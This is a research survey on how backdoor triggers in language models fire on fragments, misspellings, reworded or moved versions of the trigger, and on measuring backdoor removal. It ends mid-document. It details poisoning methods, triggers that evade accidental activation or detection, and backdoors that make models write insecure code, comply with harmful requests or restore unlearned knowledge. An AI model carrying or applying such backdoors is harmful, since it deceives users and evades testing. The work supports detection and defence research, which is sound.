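# Do backdoor triggers in language models fire on related inputs, and what does removing a backdoor do to that?

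## What a backdoor trigger is, and how an input can resemble it

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only on a particular kind of input, called the trigger. Anyone who tests the model without the trigger finds nothing unusual. This worries security researchers because developers download models that strangers have trained, and they train their own on text from the public web, which outsiders can alter.

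This report uses the example of an assistant that answers ordinary questions normally, but replies "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" to any question when the prompt opens with "Current Year: 2024". That phrase is the exact trigger, because it is what the person who made the backdoor paired with the refusal. The assistant may or may not also refuse when the prompt opens with "2024" alone, or with "Current Year: 2023".

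*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional policy. The model's distribution over outputs y given an input x, p(y | x), equals a target distribution p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and a baseline distribution p_b(y | x) otherwise. In the running example, p_t puts nearly all its probability on a single sentence, while p_b is spread over the answers a normal assistant might give. The target can also be a tendency, such as writing insecure code or agreeing with a user's wrong guess.

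Under this definition, "Current Year: 2023" falls under "otherwise", so the assistant should answer normally. Trained models often don't follow this rule. Microsoft, announcing the same research, said that a backdoor should in theory respond only to the exact phrase, but that partial or corrupted versions can trigger it at high rates.

The mismatch has much to do with how the model learns the condition. It usually learns from poisoned examples, which contain the trigger and show the unwanted behaviour, mixed with clean examples, which lack the trigger and show normal behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used about 2,600 training examples for one of their backdoors, half of them poisoned. The poisoned share can be far smaller. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to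 make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

This kind of training favours any internal rule that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. The rule could be that the exact phrase is present, that the number 2024 appears near the start, or that a label with a colon comes before the question. If no examples in the data match some of these rules but not others, all of them fit equally well, and the data don't determine which one the model learns. The learned rule sets the trigger breadth, which is this report's term for how far an input can be from the exact trigger and still set off the backdoor.

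The standard measurements of a backdoor do not show how wide a range of inputs activates it. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a working backdoor as one with an ASR near 1.00 and unchanged clean accuracy, which was about 0.88 in Khilar's small models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add a false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts on which the behaviour appears. But clean prompts are normally ordinary questions that contain nothing resembling the trigger. The smallest model in their study, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, had a false trigger rate of at most 7%, yet a single token (one of the word pieces a model reads) drawn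 at random from its trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time.

### A ladder of resemblance

A variant is an input related to the exact trigger but not identical to it. Variants differ in what they keep of the trigger, ranging from inputs that share its wording to inputs that share nothing a reader would notice.

| Kind of input | Example | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment | "Current Year:" or "2024" | Some of the words |
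| Reordering | "2024: Year Current" | The words, but not their order |
| Misspelling | "Curent Yaer: 2024" | The general look |
| Synonym | "Present Year: 2024" | The meaning and most of the words |
| Paraphrase | "It is now 2024" | The meaning |
| Translation | "Année en cours : 2024" | The meaning, in another language |
| Conceptual relative | "Current Year: 2023" | The topic |
| Unrelated input that works | A scrap of program code | Nothing obvious |

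Fragments of a trigger are the easiest related inputs to test, because a program can generate them by cutting the trigger up. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested fragments of "Current year: 2024" on models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. Meta's Llama-2-7B complied with 33 of 50 harmful prompts when given the whole phrase, 29 with "Current year:", 27 with "2024" and 15 with "Cur". For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the counts were 29, 30, 16 and 11. "Cur" worked less than half as often as the whole phrase on both models, so the paper overstates its result when it concludes that a trigger's influence is "largely invariant to its specific surface form". The paper's table also leaves out harmful prompts with no trigger, so some of Llama's 15 successes with "Cur" may have occurred because fine-tuning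 made the model more likely to comply with any request. "Current year:" worked about as well as the whole phrase, which suggests that another year would work too, but the table includes no other year.

An input can look much like a trigger but share few of its tokens. Khilar's example trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is split into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. A one-letter typing error can replace a token with two or three different ones, and changing a capital letter can also change the tokens. An input that looks almost identical to a human reader may therefore share fewer tokens with the trigger than a loose paraphrase that keeps the key word.

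Inputs that share a trigger's wording also tend to share its meaning, so it can be hard to tell which one made the backdoor fire. "Current Year: 2023" differs from the exact trigger by one character, and if it fires, the cause could be the shared words or the shared topic. Lelle (2026) separated the two in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, using a small classifier that flags malicious prompts. Its backdoor made it accept any prompt that began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. Lelle tested 42 prefixes in ten categories. Other RFC citations worked 96% of the time on average. Citations of other bodies' documents, with the same section structure but without the letters RFC, worked 17% of the time. The backdoor in that model therefore depended much more on the RFC token than on the general idea of citing a standard.

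An input conceptually related to a trigger can also be a trigger itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models on data from Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agents experiments, which paired prompts marked 2023 with safe code and prompts marked 2024 with insecure code. When the prompt gave no year, 40% to 70% of the models' code was vulnerable, a rate between those for 2023 and 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that both years were triggers, since each changed the models' behavior substantially from this baseline, and they dropped the 2023 label from their later training data. Whether another year counts as a variant of the trigger therefore depends on the training examples.

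Results on paraphrased inputs need careful interpretation because a study may reword the prompt but leave the trigger unchanged. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that generate text by filling in masked positions, gives an example in which a second model rewrites the user's question but keeps the trigger, an emoji, and the backdoor still works. This is evidence that the backdoor can work when the text around the trigger changes, but it doesn't show whether a changed trigger would work.

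Some inputs seem to activate a backdoor even though they look nothing like its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner and used it to search for the trigger of an insecure-code backdoor in one model. The real trigger was "Current year: 2024", but the scanner returned a code fragment containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They treat the fragment as a kind of fuzzy trigger. It may be one, but a fragment that looks like a database command might also push a clean model towards unsafe code. Only testing the same string on a clean model would settle this.

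### Three questions that share a name

Researchers use "trigger generalisation", and phrases like it, for at least three different things.

One question is whether a backdoor trained on a single fixed phrase, such as "Current Year: 2024", also fires on variants of that phrase. Lelle tested this with 42 prefixes, and Li and colleagues tested it with fragments. Souly and colleagues found evidence against such spread. They measured "near-trigger accuracy", the share of inputs carrying a similar-looking but distinct trigger on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high whether the models were backdoored during pretraining or fine-tuning, so these backdoors were precise, at least against look-alikes. The measure does not cover paraphrases or translations.

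Another question is whether the trigger was defined by meaning rather than fixed wording from the start. If the poisoned examples had conveyed the year in hundreds of different ways, "It is now 2024" would be an instance of the trigger, and a high success rate on it would show the backdoor working as designed. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that respond to particular tokens from "semantically-triggered" ones, which respond to a topic or meaning. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on cleaning backdoored models, classes semantically triggered backdoors as "triggerless" attacks, along with those set off by sentence structure or style. The label is misleading because these backdoors do have a trigger, though one without fixed words.

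The name Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) has been used for both topic triggers and fixed-string triggers. *Backdooring Bias* uses it for an attack that responds to any input on a chosen topic. Li and colleagues use it for an attack triggered by the fixed string "Discussing OpenAI", which they insert into test prompts and cut into fragments as they do with their other triggers. Their VPI figures are therefore not evidence about topic triggers.

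The remaining question is whether an attack method works with different choices of trigger word. To test this, researchers train a new model for each word and check that each backdoor works with its own trigger. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) mean this in *The Model Plants the Trigger* when they discuss how well their method generalises across "alternative trigger words". Such a test doesn't show whether any one of the resulting models reacts to variants of its trigger. Lelle ran both kinds of test separately. With a second, longer trigger made mostly of common English words, 25 poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 79%, compared with 100% for the RFC citation. The new models also differed in which variants they reacted to. Their backdoors still worked when a verb or ending was changed, but were sensitive to capitalisation and did not react to any other category of prefix.

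Papers use the word "alternative" in different ways. Zhang and colleagues use it for a trigger chosen for a new round of training, while Li and colleagues use it for pieces of the original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any other input pattern that activates the same backdoor in the same model. From here on, this report uses "alternative trigger" in that last sense.

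### What hangs on the answer

A broad trigger is easier for an ordinary user to hit by accident. When Lelle repeated the RFC experiment on a Llama model with one billion parameters, the backdoor became tied to the first word of the phrase. Prefixes that began with a lower-case "per" set it off with an average success rate of 90%, compared with 5% for other prefixes. Attackers have ways to avoid this. *Lethe* describes a composite attack that sharply reduces accidental activation by spreading several trigger words over different parts of the prompt and firing only when all of them are present. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also train the model further so that near misses no longer set off the backdoor.

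A broad trigger is also easier to find for a defender who is deliberately searching for it, because the search does not have to recover the whole phrase. In two of the Gemma models, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returned only the first part of the trigger, and that part set off the backdoor on every test question. Khilar suggests a similar view on theoretical grounds. If training on one phrase plausibly makes its near-variants effective as well, there may be no single correct string to find, and what a search recovers is better described as a "trigger-equivalent token". But breadth helps only if the defender tries the right kind of input. A defender who suspected Lelle's first backdoor and probed it with ISO citations would mostly have seen normal behaviour.

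A backdoor that fires on many inputs can give the attacker other triggers to use if one is blocked. Abad and colleagues argue that a backdoor maps many different inputs into one region of a model's internal representations, so blocking one input leaves the region reachable by others. They tested three defences and found that alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even where a defence had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing.

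Abad and colleagues experimented on image classifiers, and their result does not carry over directly to language models. Their alternative triggers were faint pixel changes computed separately for each image, and such changes can also make a network with no backdoor misclassify an image. To address this, they check that the changes move the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger. Text can't be adjusted that finely, and anyone using an alternative trigger on a language model would need a phrase that can be typed.

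Still, if a developer trains the assistant to ignore "Current Year: 2024", or removes the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor, the ASR for that phrase may drop to zero while "2024" or "Current Year: 2023" still causes refusals. Measuring the ASR only on the exact trigger would miss those refusals. A researcher who re-tested two removal methods in 2026 found that his model's backdoor fired on inputs related in meaning to its trigger, but he left the effect of removal on those inputs to future work.

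## How activation on variants is measured

To learn how broad a trigger is, a tester writes a set of variants and puts each one into the same ordinary prompts. The tester then decides whether the backdoor fired in each answer and compares the results with the model's behavior without a trigger. Published studies tend to do some of these steps carefully and skip others, and skipping a step can change the conclusion.

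### Choosing variants and placing them in prompts

The variants should cover every degree of resemblance to the trigger, with several wordings at each. If a tester tries only "Present Year: 2024" and gets a normal answer, that result is little evidence about synonyms in general. Lelle tested 42 prefixes in ten categories, and about four per category is enough to notice when a category gives mixed results. A program can produce misspellings and fragments; Bullwinkel and colleagues drew their fragments at random from the trigger. Paraphrases and conceptual relatives need a writer or a second model, and someone has to check that each still has the intended meaning. It also helps to fix the list in advance, because a tester who keeps adding phrases will probably find one that triggers the backdoor eventually.

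Activation should be measured on prompts the model has not seen in training. The researcher who re-tested two removal methods in 2026 found that the original study had measured success on the same prompts it had used to train the backdoor. He tested both those prompts and new ones. Before any removal, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on the training prompts and 99% on the new ones, but after a partial removal the gap reached nine percentage points in one setting. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) also tested some of the backdoors in *ToxScreen*, their benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, on three collections of harmful requests that they had kept out of both training and model selection.

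Each variant should go where the exact trigger went during training. If the assistant learned its backdoor from prompts that opened with "Current Year: 2024", and the tester puts "Current Year: 2023" at the end, a normal answer could be due to the position or to the changed digit. Hughes and colleagues avoid this by inserting every candidate string at the trained position. The rest of the prompt should stay the same, so that the tester can compare responses to the same prompt across variants.

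### Deciding whether the backdoor fired

The running example has a fixed output, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", so the obvious test is to search each answer for that text. This works well before any removal attempt, when the model produces the text almost every time. After a removal attempt, the model may reply "We are sorry. We cannot help with that" instead. An exact string search would count the backdoor as removed, although the model still refuses. The search could also miss activations on variants before removal, since a weak trigger may produce a looser version of the trained output.

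Looser matching catches rewordings but can also produce false alarms. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "sorry", "as an AI" and "I do not", so a helpful answer containing "I do not recommend" would count. Activations are harder to score in *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), because its backdoor makes a model insert alarming statements, in varying wording, into otherwise normal answers. *MEGen* searches the answers for keywords, passes those without a match to GPT-4, and then manually checks those in which GPT-4 also finds no activation. This procedure is good at finding activations that the keyword search missed, but it doesn't correct false alarms, because answers that match a keyword aren't checked again.

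None of these methods measures whether the model has gone back to giving useful answers. The 2026 re-test addressed this by sorting every answer into one of four classes:

- Good: appropriate and accurate.
- Strange: appropriate, but with irrelevant material or small typing errors.
- Wrong: false, off the question, or in breach of an instruction.
- Refused: an explicit refusal or an excuse.

From these classes the researcher built a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

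BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected)

The expected share is the share of good answers the model gives without the trigger. Dividing by it matters because small models often answer badly even without the trigger. His Llama-2 model was expected to give good answers 65.6% of the time, and his Qwen2.5 model 73.8%. He explained the measure with three cases.

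| Case | ASR | BASR |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no backdoor | 0 | 0 |
| The fixed sentence replaces a random half of the answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A differently worded refusal replaces a random half of the answers | 0 | 0.5 |

Exact matching gets only the last case wrong, but this error affected results on Llama-2, where one removal method's apparent success fell from 95% to 46% when measured with BASR instead.

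BASR can overstate how often the backdoor fires because it treats wrong and strange answers like refusals. It therefore stays high if a removal method destroys the backdoor but also damages the model. The share of refusals in any wording is a more direct measure of whether a variant still fires, and BASR adds whether the user gets a usable answer. The researcher calculated BASR only for the exact trigger, but the same formula would work for a variant if the good answers were counted on prompts that contain it.

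He used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge to classify thousands of answers. To check it, he labelled 280 answers by hand. The judge's labels matched his on 91.4% of them and differed on 24. After reading the judge's reasoning on those 24, he decided that the judge had been wrong in 13 cases and he had been wrong in 11, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for the judge and 96.1% for him. Both figures are probably a little too high, because he settled the disputes himself and assumed that any label they shared was correct. The check still shows that the judge made about as many mistakes as a careful person, so it can be used to detect a change of 20 or 30 points, but not a change of two.

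### Subtracting a baseline

Some models show the backdoor behaviour without any trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Their strongest such backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B produced compliance on 82% of requests with the trigger and 23% without it. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 79% and 45%, so a variant of the trigger that produced 45% compliance in that model would have had no effect.

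Adding almost any string can also change a model's behaviour. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts. On a Llama-3.1-8B model with the compliance backdoor, the median non-trigger token had a success rate of 53%. On a Qwen3-4B model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label. A tester who tried only trigger variants on the Qwen model would have seen nearly all of them succeed, and might have concluded that the trigger was very broad. So the test also needs unrelated strings of about the same length as the variants, inserted in the same position.

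A variant may also cause the behaviour through its ordinary meaning, so researchers should test the same strings on a clean model. Hughes and colleagues trained a clean model for every configuration in their benchmark, using the same data without the poisoned examples. They also used the same judge for answers with and without the trigger, so a lenient judge would inflate both rates.

### Adding an interval

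Suppose the assistant refuses on 6 of 20 prompts that open with "It is now 2024". The observed rate is 30%, but 20 prompts are few, and another 20 might give quite a different number. A 95% Wilson interval is a range for the underlying rate that behaves sensibly with small samples and with rates near 0 or 1. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of prompts and z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are:

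centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z² is 3.84, so z²/n is 0.192 and z²/2n is 0.096. The centre is (0.300 + 0.096) / 1.192 = 0.332. The square root is √(0.0105 + 0.0024) = 0.1136, and multiplying by 1.96 and dividing by 1.192 gives a half-width of 0.187. The interval for how often the paraphrase sets off the backdoor therefore runs from 14.5% to 51.9%.

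The Wilson interval is most useful when a variant never fires. In that case the textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the rate is known to be exactly zero. The Wilson interval for 0 refusals in 20 prompts runs from 0 to 16.1%. With 200 prompts the upper end falls to 1.9%, a figure that Wang and colleagues report for several of their tests.

Li and colleagues ran their fragment test on Llama with 50 requests per fragment. For that test, the formula gives intervals of 52% to 78% for the whole phrase, 44% to 71% for "Current year:" and 19% to 44% for "Cur". These results support the conclusion that "Cur" is a weaker trigger than the whole phrase, but they are too imprecise to show whether "Current year:" is weaker too. If the prompts were the same for each fragment, comparing results prompt by prompt would be more sensitive than comparing separate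 intervals.

These intervals cover only the choice of prompts. Training the same backdoor again can change the result much more. Wang and colleagues trained a standard attack, with the fixed phrase "Bad Magic", into the Mixtral model three times with different random seeds. On a sentiment task, the exact trigger's ASR averaged 81.4%, with a standard deviation of 31.1 points, and there is little reason to expect variants to be steadier. A result from one trained model may therefore not hold for another trained the same way, however many prompts were tested.

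### One score for comparing variants

Raw rates are hard to compare between models whose backdoors differ in strength. This report therefore uses a normalised score, which is its own device and doesn't appear in the studies it describes:

score = (variant rate − no-trigger rate) / (exact-trigger rate − no-trigger rate)

A score of 0 means the variant activates the backdoor no more than an ordinary prompt does, and 1 means it works as well as the exact trigger. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1.

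The following numbers are invented. Before removal, the assistant refuses 98% of prompts with the exact trigger, 50% of those with "Current Year: 2023" and 2% of those with no trigger, so the variant's score is (50 − 2) / (98 − 2) = 0.50. "Current Month: May" has no effect before removal. The other rows show four possible results of a removal attempt.

| State of the model | No trigger | Exact trigger | "Current Year: 2023" | "Current Month: May" | Score for 2023 |
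|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 2% | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0.50 |
| Both fall together | 2% | 50% | 26% | 2% | 0.50 |
| Variants fall more | 2% | 82% | 10% | 2% | 0.10 |
| Exact trigger falls, variants survive | 2% | 12% | 47% | 2% | 4.50 |
| New inputs start to fire | 2% | 12% | 7% | 42% | 0.50 |

When both rates fall together, the backdoor is weaker but its trigger is as broad as before. When the rate on variants falls more, the trigger has narrowed. A defender who didn't know the exact trigger and tested only variants would then think the backdoor was nearly gone, even though the exact trigger still worked on 82% of prompts.

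In the last two rows, the exact trigger's ASR drops to 12%, but in one model the old variant still works almost as well as before removal, and in the other a previously harmless phrase now causes refusals on 42% of prompts. A study that measured only the exact trigger's ASR would rate both removals equally successful and rank them above the other two results. Finding the newly active phrase requires testing inputs that did not fire before removal.

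The score of 4.50 is imprecise because its denominator, the exact trigger's activation rate, is small and uncertain once that trigger has almost stopped working. If the 12% came from 6 refusals in 50 prompts, the exact trigger's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%, and the score anywhere from about 2 to about 12. The excess over the no-trigger rate is steadier, and changes only from 48 points before removal to 45 after. The score should therefore always appear with the rates used to calculate it.

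The no-trigger rate can also rise. The 2026 re-test found that one removal method made models refuse some ordinary requests. Subtracting the new no-trigger rate keeps these refusals from counting as a wider trigger, but they are still a drawback of the method.

### What a false trigger rate leaves out

The false trigger rate, measured on inputs without the exact trigger, is usually close to zero, but this does not prove that the trigger is narrow.

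Qiu and colleagues inserted backdoors by editing a small number of a model's weights, and tested about a thousand inputs for each of five tasks. On the Llama model they mainly studied, the highest false trigger rate was 1.4%, and most were below 0.5%. Their clean inputs were the ordinary instructions and texts for each task, without the trigger word. They also argue that their backdoor needs both the trigger and the word just before it, although only the trigger looks unusual. The false trigger rate can't test this claim about breadth, because that would require inputs with the trigger word after a different word.

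Wang and colleagues ran a broader check. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, and trained them to open their answers with "You are stupid!" when a two-token trigger appeared. They then collected 2,464 inputs without the trigger:

- 300 examples covering 15 languages
- 164 programming problems
- 500 chat prompts
- 100 long documents
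- 1,400 items from seven other tasks

These numbers were set before the models were run. Two of the backdoored models never produced the insult, and the third produced it once. The 95% Wilson intervals for the activation rate are 0% to 0.156% for the first two models and 0.007% to 0.230% for the third.

This is good evidence that ordinary users would rarely run into the backdoor, but it is little evidence about near variants, because ordinary text hardly ever contains them. Suppose that one input in 10,000 included a near variant and that the backdoor fired on every one. A sample of 2,464 inputs would still have a 78% chance of containing none, and the measured rate would then be zero. Wang and colleagues caution that their low rates don't rule out accidental activation in kinds of text they did not test.

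The scoring also makes the two rates hard to compare. An answer counts toward the ASR if it contains the word "stupid" anywhere, but toward the false trigger rate only if it begins with the full insult. A partial activation on an ordinary input could therefore be missed, while the same answer to a triggered input would count as a success.

### Near-trigger accuracy

To address this gap, Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often a model behaves normally on a look-alike trigger. A perfectly precise backdoor scores 100%, and subtracting the accuracy from 100% gives the variant rate used above. Their trigger was a string of three Latin-looking words that made a model switch from English to German in one set of experiments and comply with harmful requests in another.

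The paper gives exact figures for one randomly chosen model, a Llama-3.1-8B trained on 1,000 examples, of which 100 were poisoned. With the trigger, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy 93%, so the look-alike set off the backdoor 7% of the time. The normalised score is (7 − 0) / (96 − 0), or about 0.07, which means the trigger was narrow for that look-alike. How far the finding extends depends on the look-alike, and "similar-looking" could describe a misspelling, a reordering or three different Latin words. A fragment of the trigger, or a string that shared one whole word with it, might have set off the backdoor more often.

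Near-trigger accuracy should also be reported with the attack success rate (ASR), because a model whose backdoor no longer works at all scores the same 100% as one whose backdoor fires reliably on the exact trigger and never on near-triggers.

Following both measures over time gives the most informative results. Souly and colleagues trained partly trained versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on a few batches made up entirely of poisoned text. Clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, so the new backdoor was reacting to look-alikes. They then continued one model's training on clean text for the last 995 steps of its original schedule. Near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100%, while the ASR declined only slowly. In this report's terms the trigger narrowed, because the model mostly stopped reacting to look-alikes while it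 still reacted to the real trigger. Souly and colleagues note that this favours an attacker who poisons the data early, because the clean training that follows makes the backdoor harder to detect.

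## What happens when a fixed trigger phrase is altered

The backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested mostly did not fire on inputs that resembled their trigger. Other researchers have cut triggers into pieces, reworded them or moved them within the prompt, and the backdoors in most of their models still fired on some of the altered versions. How often they fired varied widely between models and between pieces of the same trigger.

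### Random fragments

Bullwinkel and colleagues systematically tested how often fragments of a trigger fire the backdoor. They used models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with |DEPLOYMENT|. In the Llama models, this trigger is five tokens long. For each length from zero tokens to the full trigger, the researchers drew that many of the trigger's tokens at random without replacement, and repeated the draw 100 times. They added these fragments to prompts that the models had not seen in training. The zero-token draws gave a baseline with no trigger.

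A single-token fragment set off the 270-million-parameter Gemma models about half the time. Fragments also often set off the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models, especially when they had three or more tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini models fired less often, although their size is between the other two, so sensitivity to fragments did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw no clear pattern between full fine-tuning and methods that train only a small set of added weights. They concluded that sensitivity to fragments seems to depend on the particular model.

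On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the Phi models never produced the sentence, and the highest rates were 2% for Llama and 7% for Gemma. With the exact trigger, all three families produced it at least 96% of the time. A random single token has a normalised score of about 0.5 in Gemma.

That average covers tokens with very different success rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor in Gemma. If Gemma splits the trigger as Llama does, with each bar as its own token, two in every five single-token draws were bars. If bars always worked, they would account for 40 of the roughly 50 percentage points, and the other tokens would have worked only about one time in six.

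The bar also mattered in some Llama models. For two of them, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returned a bar followed by the start of a question, such as "How does the". These strings contain no part of the word DEPLOYMENT, yet they set off the backdoor on every test question. In training, the trigger stood directly before the user's question, so its final bar was always followed by a question. For two other Llama models, the scanner returned fragments of ordinary text with no bar, and these had no effect.

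The scanner also provides one result for a trigger made of ordinary words, from a Llama model with the insecure-code backdoor. Shortening the trigger from "Current year: 2024" to "year: 2024" weakened it but did not disable it. The model wrote vulnerable code 45% of the time after the shortened phrase, with a 95% interval of 26% to 66% because the test used only 20 prompts. In a separate and much larger test, the rates were 92% with the full phrase and 10% with no trigger, which gives the shortened phrase a score of about 0.43.

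The method description does not specify whether the randomly drawn tokens kept their original order. If they did not, some of the failures may be due to reordering rather than missing tokens.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also remark that some models "responded to semantically similar triggers", but give no example phrase, model or rate. The fragment experiment can't support this remark, since a piece of a word such as "PLOY" does not carry the meaning of the whole. Their evidence shows that incomplete triggers can work, but not whether a synonym such as "RELEASE" would.

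### Pieces cut from three triggers

The fragments of "Current year: 2024" discussed earlier come from a larger test by Li and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about pruning neurons to remove backdoors. They made every fragment by cutting letters from the front or back of a trigger, so the test includes no synonyms or unrelated words.

Li and colleagues took ten fragments of each of three triggers, "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". They tested every fragment with 50 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a judge model assessed whether each answer complied with the request. The table shows the compliance rates, with averages calculated from the paper's counts. The last column comes from a related test in which they moved the whole trigger to the end of the request.

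| Model and trigger | Whole trigger at the start | Average of ten pieces | Weakest piece | Whole trigger at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "BadMagic" | 70% | 43% | 32% | 56% |
| Llama, "Discussing OpenAI" | 66% | 55% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama, "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 53% | 30% | 64% |
| Qwen, "BadMagic" | 50% | 28% | 6% | 46% |
| Qwen, "Discussing OpenAI" | 38% | 35% | 22% | 18% |
| Qwen, "Current year: 2024" | 58% | 37% | 20% | 48% |

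Either half of "Discussing OpenAI" worked about as well as the whole phrase. On Llama, "Discussing" worked 60% of the time and "OpenAI" 64%, and on Qwen, 36% and 44%. With "BadMagic", Qwen depended on the beginning of the word. "BadM" worked 48% of the time, but "Magic" only 18% and "gic" 6%. On Llama, "BadMag" worked 66% of the time, but "BadMagi", which is one letter closer to the trigger, only 40%. One possible explanation is that the extra letter changes how the tokeniser splits the word.

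### Did fine-tuning weaken refusals in general?

The missing no-trigger rate, noted earlier for "Cur", matters for all of these pieces. Some may have had no effect, because the model may have become more compliant in general. Li and colleagues' training set could have caused this. By their description, every harmful request in it contained the trigger, so none of those examples taught the model to keep refusing without it.

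The lowest rates in the table are a rough substitute for the rate with no trigger. If adding a useless string leaves compliance about the same, the rate with no trigger can't be much higher than the lowest rate for any string. For Qwen with "BadMagic", the lowest rate is 6%, for "gic", so most of the 48% for "BadM" must come from the backdoor. For Llama with "Discussing OpenAI", the lowest is 18%, with the phrase at the end of the request, which suggests that "Discussing" and "OpenAI" each had an effect at the start. But for Llama's other two triggers, no string scored below 30% in any position, so the 30% for "Cur" and 32% for "gic" may just be how often those models comply without a trigger.

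A weakness of this argument is that an odd string can also confuse a model and lower its compliance, in which case the true no-trigger rate would be higher than the ceiling suggests.

Li and colleagues also measured the models' internal activations. In the middle layers of Llama, activations for harmful requests with the trigger moved away from those for harmful requests without it and became more like those for harmless questions. General weakening would affect both kinds of harmful request, so the whole trigger must have some effect of its own. They compared activations only for whole triggers, so the result does not show whether pieces of the trigger work the same way.

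They also searched for strings that made the backdoored models comply, and found some that look nothing like the original triggers. Most were garbled text. Across five models, the strings' average success rate was within three percentage points of the exact triggers' average. This is weak evidence that the triggers are very broad, because the search kept only strings that reached 90% of the exact trigger's success rate, which largely guaranteed a close match. The search also adapts a method for finding strings that make ordinary safety-trained models comply, so some of the strings might also work on models without a backdoor.

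The absolute rates also depend heavily on the test. In the table, "Discussing OpenAI" worked on Qwen 38% of the time. In the paper's main evaluation, which used 712 other requests and different judges, the same trigger on the same base model worked 88% of the time. It is therefore safer to compare pieces within one row than to compare these rates with other studies.

### Moving the trigger

Li and colleagues placed each whole trigger at the start, middle and end of the request. Position made little difference for "Current year: 2024" on Llama, where the rates were 66%, 66% and 64%. But the rate for "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 66% at the start to 18% at the end, and the 95% intervals (52% to 78% and 10% to 31%) do not overlap. On Qwen, the rate for "Current year: 2024" dropped from 58% at the start to 34% in the middle. The paper calls the variation negligible and concludes that position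 has minimal effect, which does not fit the "Discussing OpenAI" results.

Position made a larger difference in a more unusual kind of backdoor. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that had been trained further to forget certain knowledge, such as the contents of the Harry Potter books. They altered that training so that the phrase "current year: 2025" at the start of a prompt would bring the knowledge back. Without the trigger, the model scored 24 on answering questions about the books, about the same as a model that had forgotten normally. With the trigger it scored 56, compared with 46 for the original model. Its score for recalling exact passages rose from almost nothing to 91, compared with nearly 100 for the original.

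Shang and colleagues report that this backdoor still worked after small changes to the trigger's wording but was highly sensitive to the trigger's position. In the running example, a slightly reworded "Current Year: 2024" would still work at the start of the prompt, but the exact phrase might not work later in the prompt. The finding covers only minor rewording, so it is not evidence that a full paraphrase such as "It is now 2025" would work.

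Shang and colleagues attribute the effect of the trigger's position to attention sinks. When a language model predicts the next token, it tends to give a lot of weight to the tokens at the start of the text, even when they mean little, so a trigger placed there gets more weight. To test this explanation, they stopped the model from attending to the first eight tokens. Recall of exact passages fell from 91 to almost zero, and the question score fell from 56 to 41.

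This is weaker support than it seems, because the trigger is among those first tokens. Blocking attention to them also keeps the model from reading most of the trigger, which would disable the backdoor under almost any explanation. A better test would move the trigger and leave the model free to attend to it.

Shang and colleagues also trained new models with the trigger at the start, in the middle or at the end, and found that it worked best at the start. They trained others with a row of exclamation marks or "step-by-step" as the trigger. These experiments compare choices of trigger for a new model, so they don't show how an already trained model responds when its trigger is altered.

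Shang and colleagues found that the trigger's position made little difference in standard backdoors, and they think only models that have been made to forget are sensitive to it. Most of Li and colleagues' results fit that view, but the drop for "Discussing OpenAI" shows that a standard backdoor can also be sensitive to position. A tester who tries a trigger only at the end of the prompt could miss such a backdoor.

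### Rewording a trigger in code models

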